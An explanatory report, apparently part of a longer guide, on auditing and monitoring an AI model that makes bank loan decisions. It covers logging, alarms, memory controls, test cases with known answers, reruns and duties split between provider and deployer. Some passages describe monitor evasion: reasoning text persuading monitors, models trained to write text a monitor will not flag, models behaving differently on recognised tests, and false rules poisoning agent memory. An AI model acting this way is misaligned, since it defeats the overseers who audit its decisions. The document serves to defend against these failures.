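Delay matters less here than in many systems, such as fraud checks on card payments, because an applicant can wait an extra minute. Solozobov considers full records infeasible at very high speeds, and proposes a minimal record for every decision, with fuller ones for decisions that are risky or made with low confidence. But a model can be confidently wrong, and the bank would then have the thinnest record of the case it most needs to examine. The text comes to only 320 MB a day, so the bank has no reason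 to leave any of it out.

Even if every run gets a live check, staff should read a random sample of the runs that passed, because otherwise the bank can't find out what its checks miss. In the earlier example, 9,350 decisions a day passed the check and 40 of them were wrong. If staff reworked 100 of these at random each day, they would find about 13 errors a month, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. The sample should be larger for a few days after any change to the model, the prompt or the software.

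A complaint justifies a full investigation. The first step, which is easy to forget, is to stop the automatic deletion of that run's record. Most people whom the bank wrongly refuses will never complain, so investigators should then search for other runs with the same model version and the same feature, in this case a debt with fewer than 10 payments left.

### What an alarm triggers

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a step that can settle the doubt. Yu and colleagues propose splitting an answer into claims and labeling each one supported, unsupported or unknown. Unknown claims never count as supported. Instead, the system searches for more evidence, asks the user a question, refers the claim to a person or declines to answer.

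| Alarm | First response | If the doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model used an old version of the policy | Retrieve the current one and run the case again | Ask a loan officer |
| The bank's program gets a different debt ratio | Recompute it from the original documents | Ask a loan officer |
| The application doesn't give the number of payments left | Ask the applicant | Withhold the decision |
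| A judge or probe gives a high score but names no fault | Run a stronger check | Ask a loan officer |
| The trace is missing | Work out the decision independently | Withhold the decision |

If a model's answer fails the check and a retry also fails, the case should go to a person, because retrying until an answer passes can let a wrong one through. Suppose the model gets a difficult application wrong 90% of the time, and the check catches 80% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. Each attempt then has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 probability of being wrong and passing, and a 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 probability of being right and passing. If the model retries until an answer passes, that answer will be wrong about 65% of the time.

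Staff time for reviewing alarms is the scarce resource. The check in the earlier example raised 650 alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 54 hours, or the full working day of seven loan officers. The system has to resolve most alarms through retrieval and recomputation before anyone sees them.

How much to withhold is a policy choice, and Yu and colleagues describe it with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of requests that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. In their example, a system answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%. If the bank held back all 650 flagged decisions, it would release 9,350 with 40 errors. Its coverage would be 93.5% and its selective risk about 0.43%, which would meet a limit of 0.5% but not one of 0.2%. The bank should set its risk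 limit and minimum coverage before it sees the results. If no threshold meets both, it should automate fewer decisions.

A loan officer who reads a fluent reasoning trace may agree with it without checking it. Yu and colleagues note that reasoning text may persuade even an automated monitor. The officer should therefore read the application and the policy and work out the ratio before opening the model's answer. Managers can also slip a few applications with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the officers catch.

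Solozobov's schema has fields for who overrode a decision, why, and how long they took, and it requires the name and reason when a person changes the system's output. The bank should record the same details when the reviewer agrees with the system, because careless reviews will be among those approvals. An officer who approved 90 decisions in a row, spending four seconds on each, probably didn't recompute any of them.

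### Rules for writing to memory

A wrong rule in an agent's memory can harm everyone who applies afterwards, so saving a conclusion should require better evidence than using it for one applicant. The bank could let the model propose entries and have the software save only those that a policy document supports or a person has approved. The software would hold other proposals in quarantine, where later runs can't read them. It would record each saved entry's source, the run that produced it and an expiry date.

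Yu and colleagues' review of existing memory controls shows how such rules can go wrong. One system, A-MAC, estimates its confidence in a proposed memory partly from how many words the memory shares with the conversation. If the conversation said that debts with fewer than 10 payments left don't count, a memory saying that they do would score very well because the wording is nearly the same. Another system, TrustMem, checks each update against both the new text and the old memory, so a mistake already in the old memory can seem to support a wrong update.

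The bank should also check for conflicts before removing duplicates, because a correction often differs from the mistake by only a word or two. In tests of the shared-memory service MemClaw, a filter for near-duplicates could reject a contradictory entry before it reached the conflict detector.

Deleting a bad memory entry does not fix what the agent has already done with it. If the loan model saves its false rule about car loans on Monday night and someone notices on Thursday night, up to 30,000 runs may have read it. The run record lists memory items so that the bank can find and correct those runs, along with any summaries or further notes the agent derived from the rule.

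### Test cases with known answers

The bank has no list of correct decisions for real applications, but it can create test applications. A program can generate random incomes and debts, calculate the right decision, and send the case through the same route as real ones throughout the day. Each test case needs a mark that stops the bank from sending a letter, but the mark must not appear in the prompt, or the model might treat test cases differently.

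Many of these cases should be close to the limits, with 9 or 10 payments left or a ratio of 39.9% or 40.1%. Some should be pairs that differ only in postcode. If the outcomes differ consistently within these pairs, the postcode affects the decisions, whatever the traces contain.

A modest number of cases will miss some problems. Suppose the bank runs 200 cases a day and the model normally gets 4 of them (2%) wrong. An alarm set at 10 errors a day would give a false warning on fewer than one day in 100, but if the true error rate doubled to 4%, it would go off on only about 28% of days. The difference becomes clear over a week, with 56 expected errors instead of 28.

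Rare software faults are harder to catch. If a routing error sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic's did at first in August 2025, at least one of the 200 cases would reach such a server on about 80% of days. If only a tenth of the answers from those servers were wrong, the bank would see a wrong answer on only about 15% of days. Checking the server field in its records would work better than waiting for wrong answers.

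The checks need testing too. Staff can take sound traces, plant a mistake in each, and count how many the judges and probes flag. Without this test, the bank won't notice when a check stops working, because a drop in alarms could also mean there were fewer errors.

### Rerunning a disputed case

When an applicant complains, the obvious response is to rerun her application. The rerun should use the logged documents and tool results, not today's versions, along with the original model, software build and settings. Even then, the result may differ. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty of reproducing results to nondeterministic models and to the data, configurations and policies around them.

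A single rerun proves very little. If the model wrongly counts a short debt once in 500 runs, the rerun will almost certainly be right, and the bank might conclude that nothing was wrong. If 20 reruns all come out right, the true error rate on that application could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 reruns. But if the mistake recurs in 15 of 20 reruns, the fault is systematic, and the bank needs to review all similar applications.

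The same caution applies when investigators compare possible causes, such as two software builds. If they run each build 20 times, 18 refusals on one and 2 on the other would show that the build matters, but 12 and 9 could easily be chance.

Reruns measure what the model tends to do with an application. If the model counts the car loan in the original trace but not in any of the reruns, the bank still owes the applicant a corrected decision.

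### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

A bank can do all of this itself if it runs a model with published weights, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider for much of the record.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Return the exact model version and software build with every response | Store them with its own prompt, documents and decision |
| Announce changes to default settings in advance | Run its test cases before and after each change |
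| Keep the full trace, or supply an encrypted copy, and open it for auditors | Store the copy and ask for access when a case needs it |
| Run probes on the activations and return the scores | Set alarm thresholds using its own labelled cases |
| Keep old versions available for reruns | Investigate while those versions still exist |
| Disclose training that could make traces less informative | Keep its monitoring results out of its own fine-tuning |

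The bank can't rely on the provider's existing logs for record-keeping. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. If an applicant complained after six months, the logs would be gone under either policy.

Providers want to keep full reasoning traces from competitors, but they could return encrypted copies, as Anthropic already does. A contract could oblige the provider to decrypt a stored copy for an independent auditor in a disputed case, so the bank would hold the evidence without learning the provider's methods. The auditor would still have to trust the provider to some extent because, according to Ansari, the signatures on such reasoning let the provider confirm that its own model produced the text but don't yet let a third party verify this independently.

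The last row of the table matters because monitoring can spoil the traces it relies on. If a developer rewards a model whenever a monitor finds no fault, the model can earn the reward by reasoning better or by writing text that the monitor doesn't flag. For this reason, Caparelli Piochi would require providers to disclose training that rewards individual reasoning steps, and any use of latent reasoning. Developers can also do this damage unintentionally by training a model to write shorter traces, which cost less. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that such training can remove the cues that monitors use while hardly changing the model's accuracy.

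The bank could do the same thing by accident if it fine-tuned its model on traces that had passed its own checks. It should keep at least one check that never influences training. With each new model version, it should also plant the same mistakes in fresh traces and see whether that check still catches as many of them.
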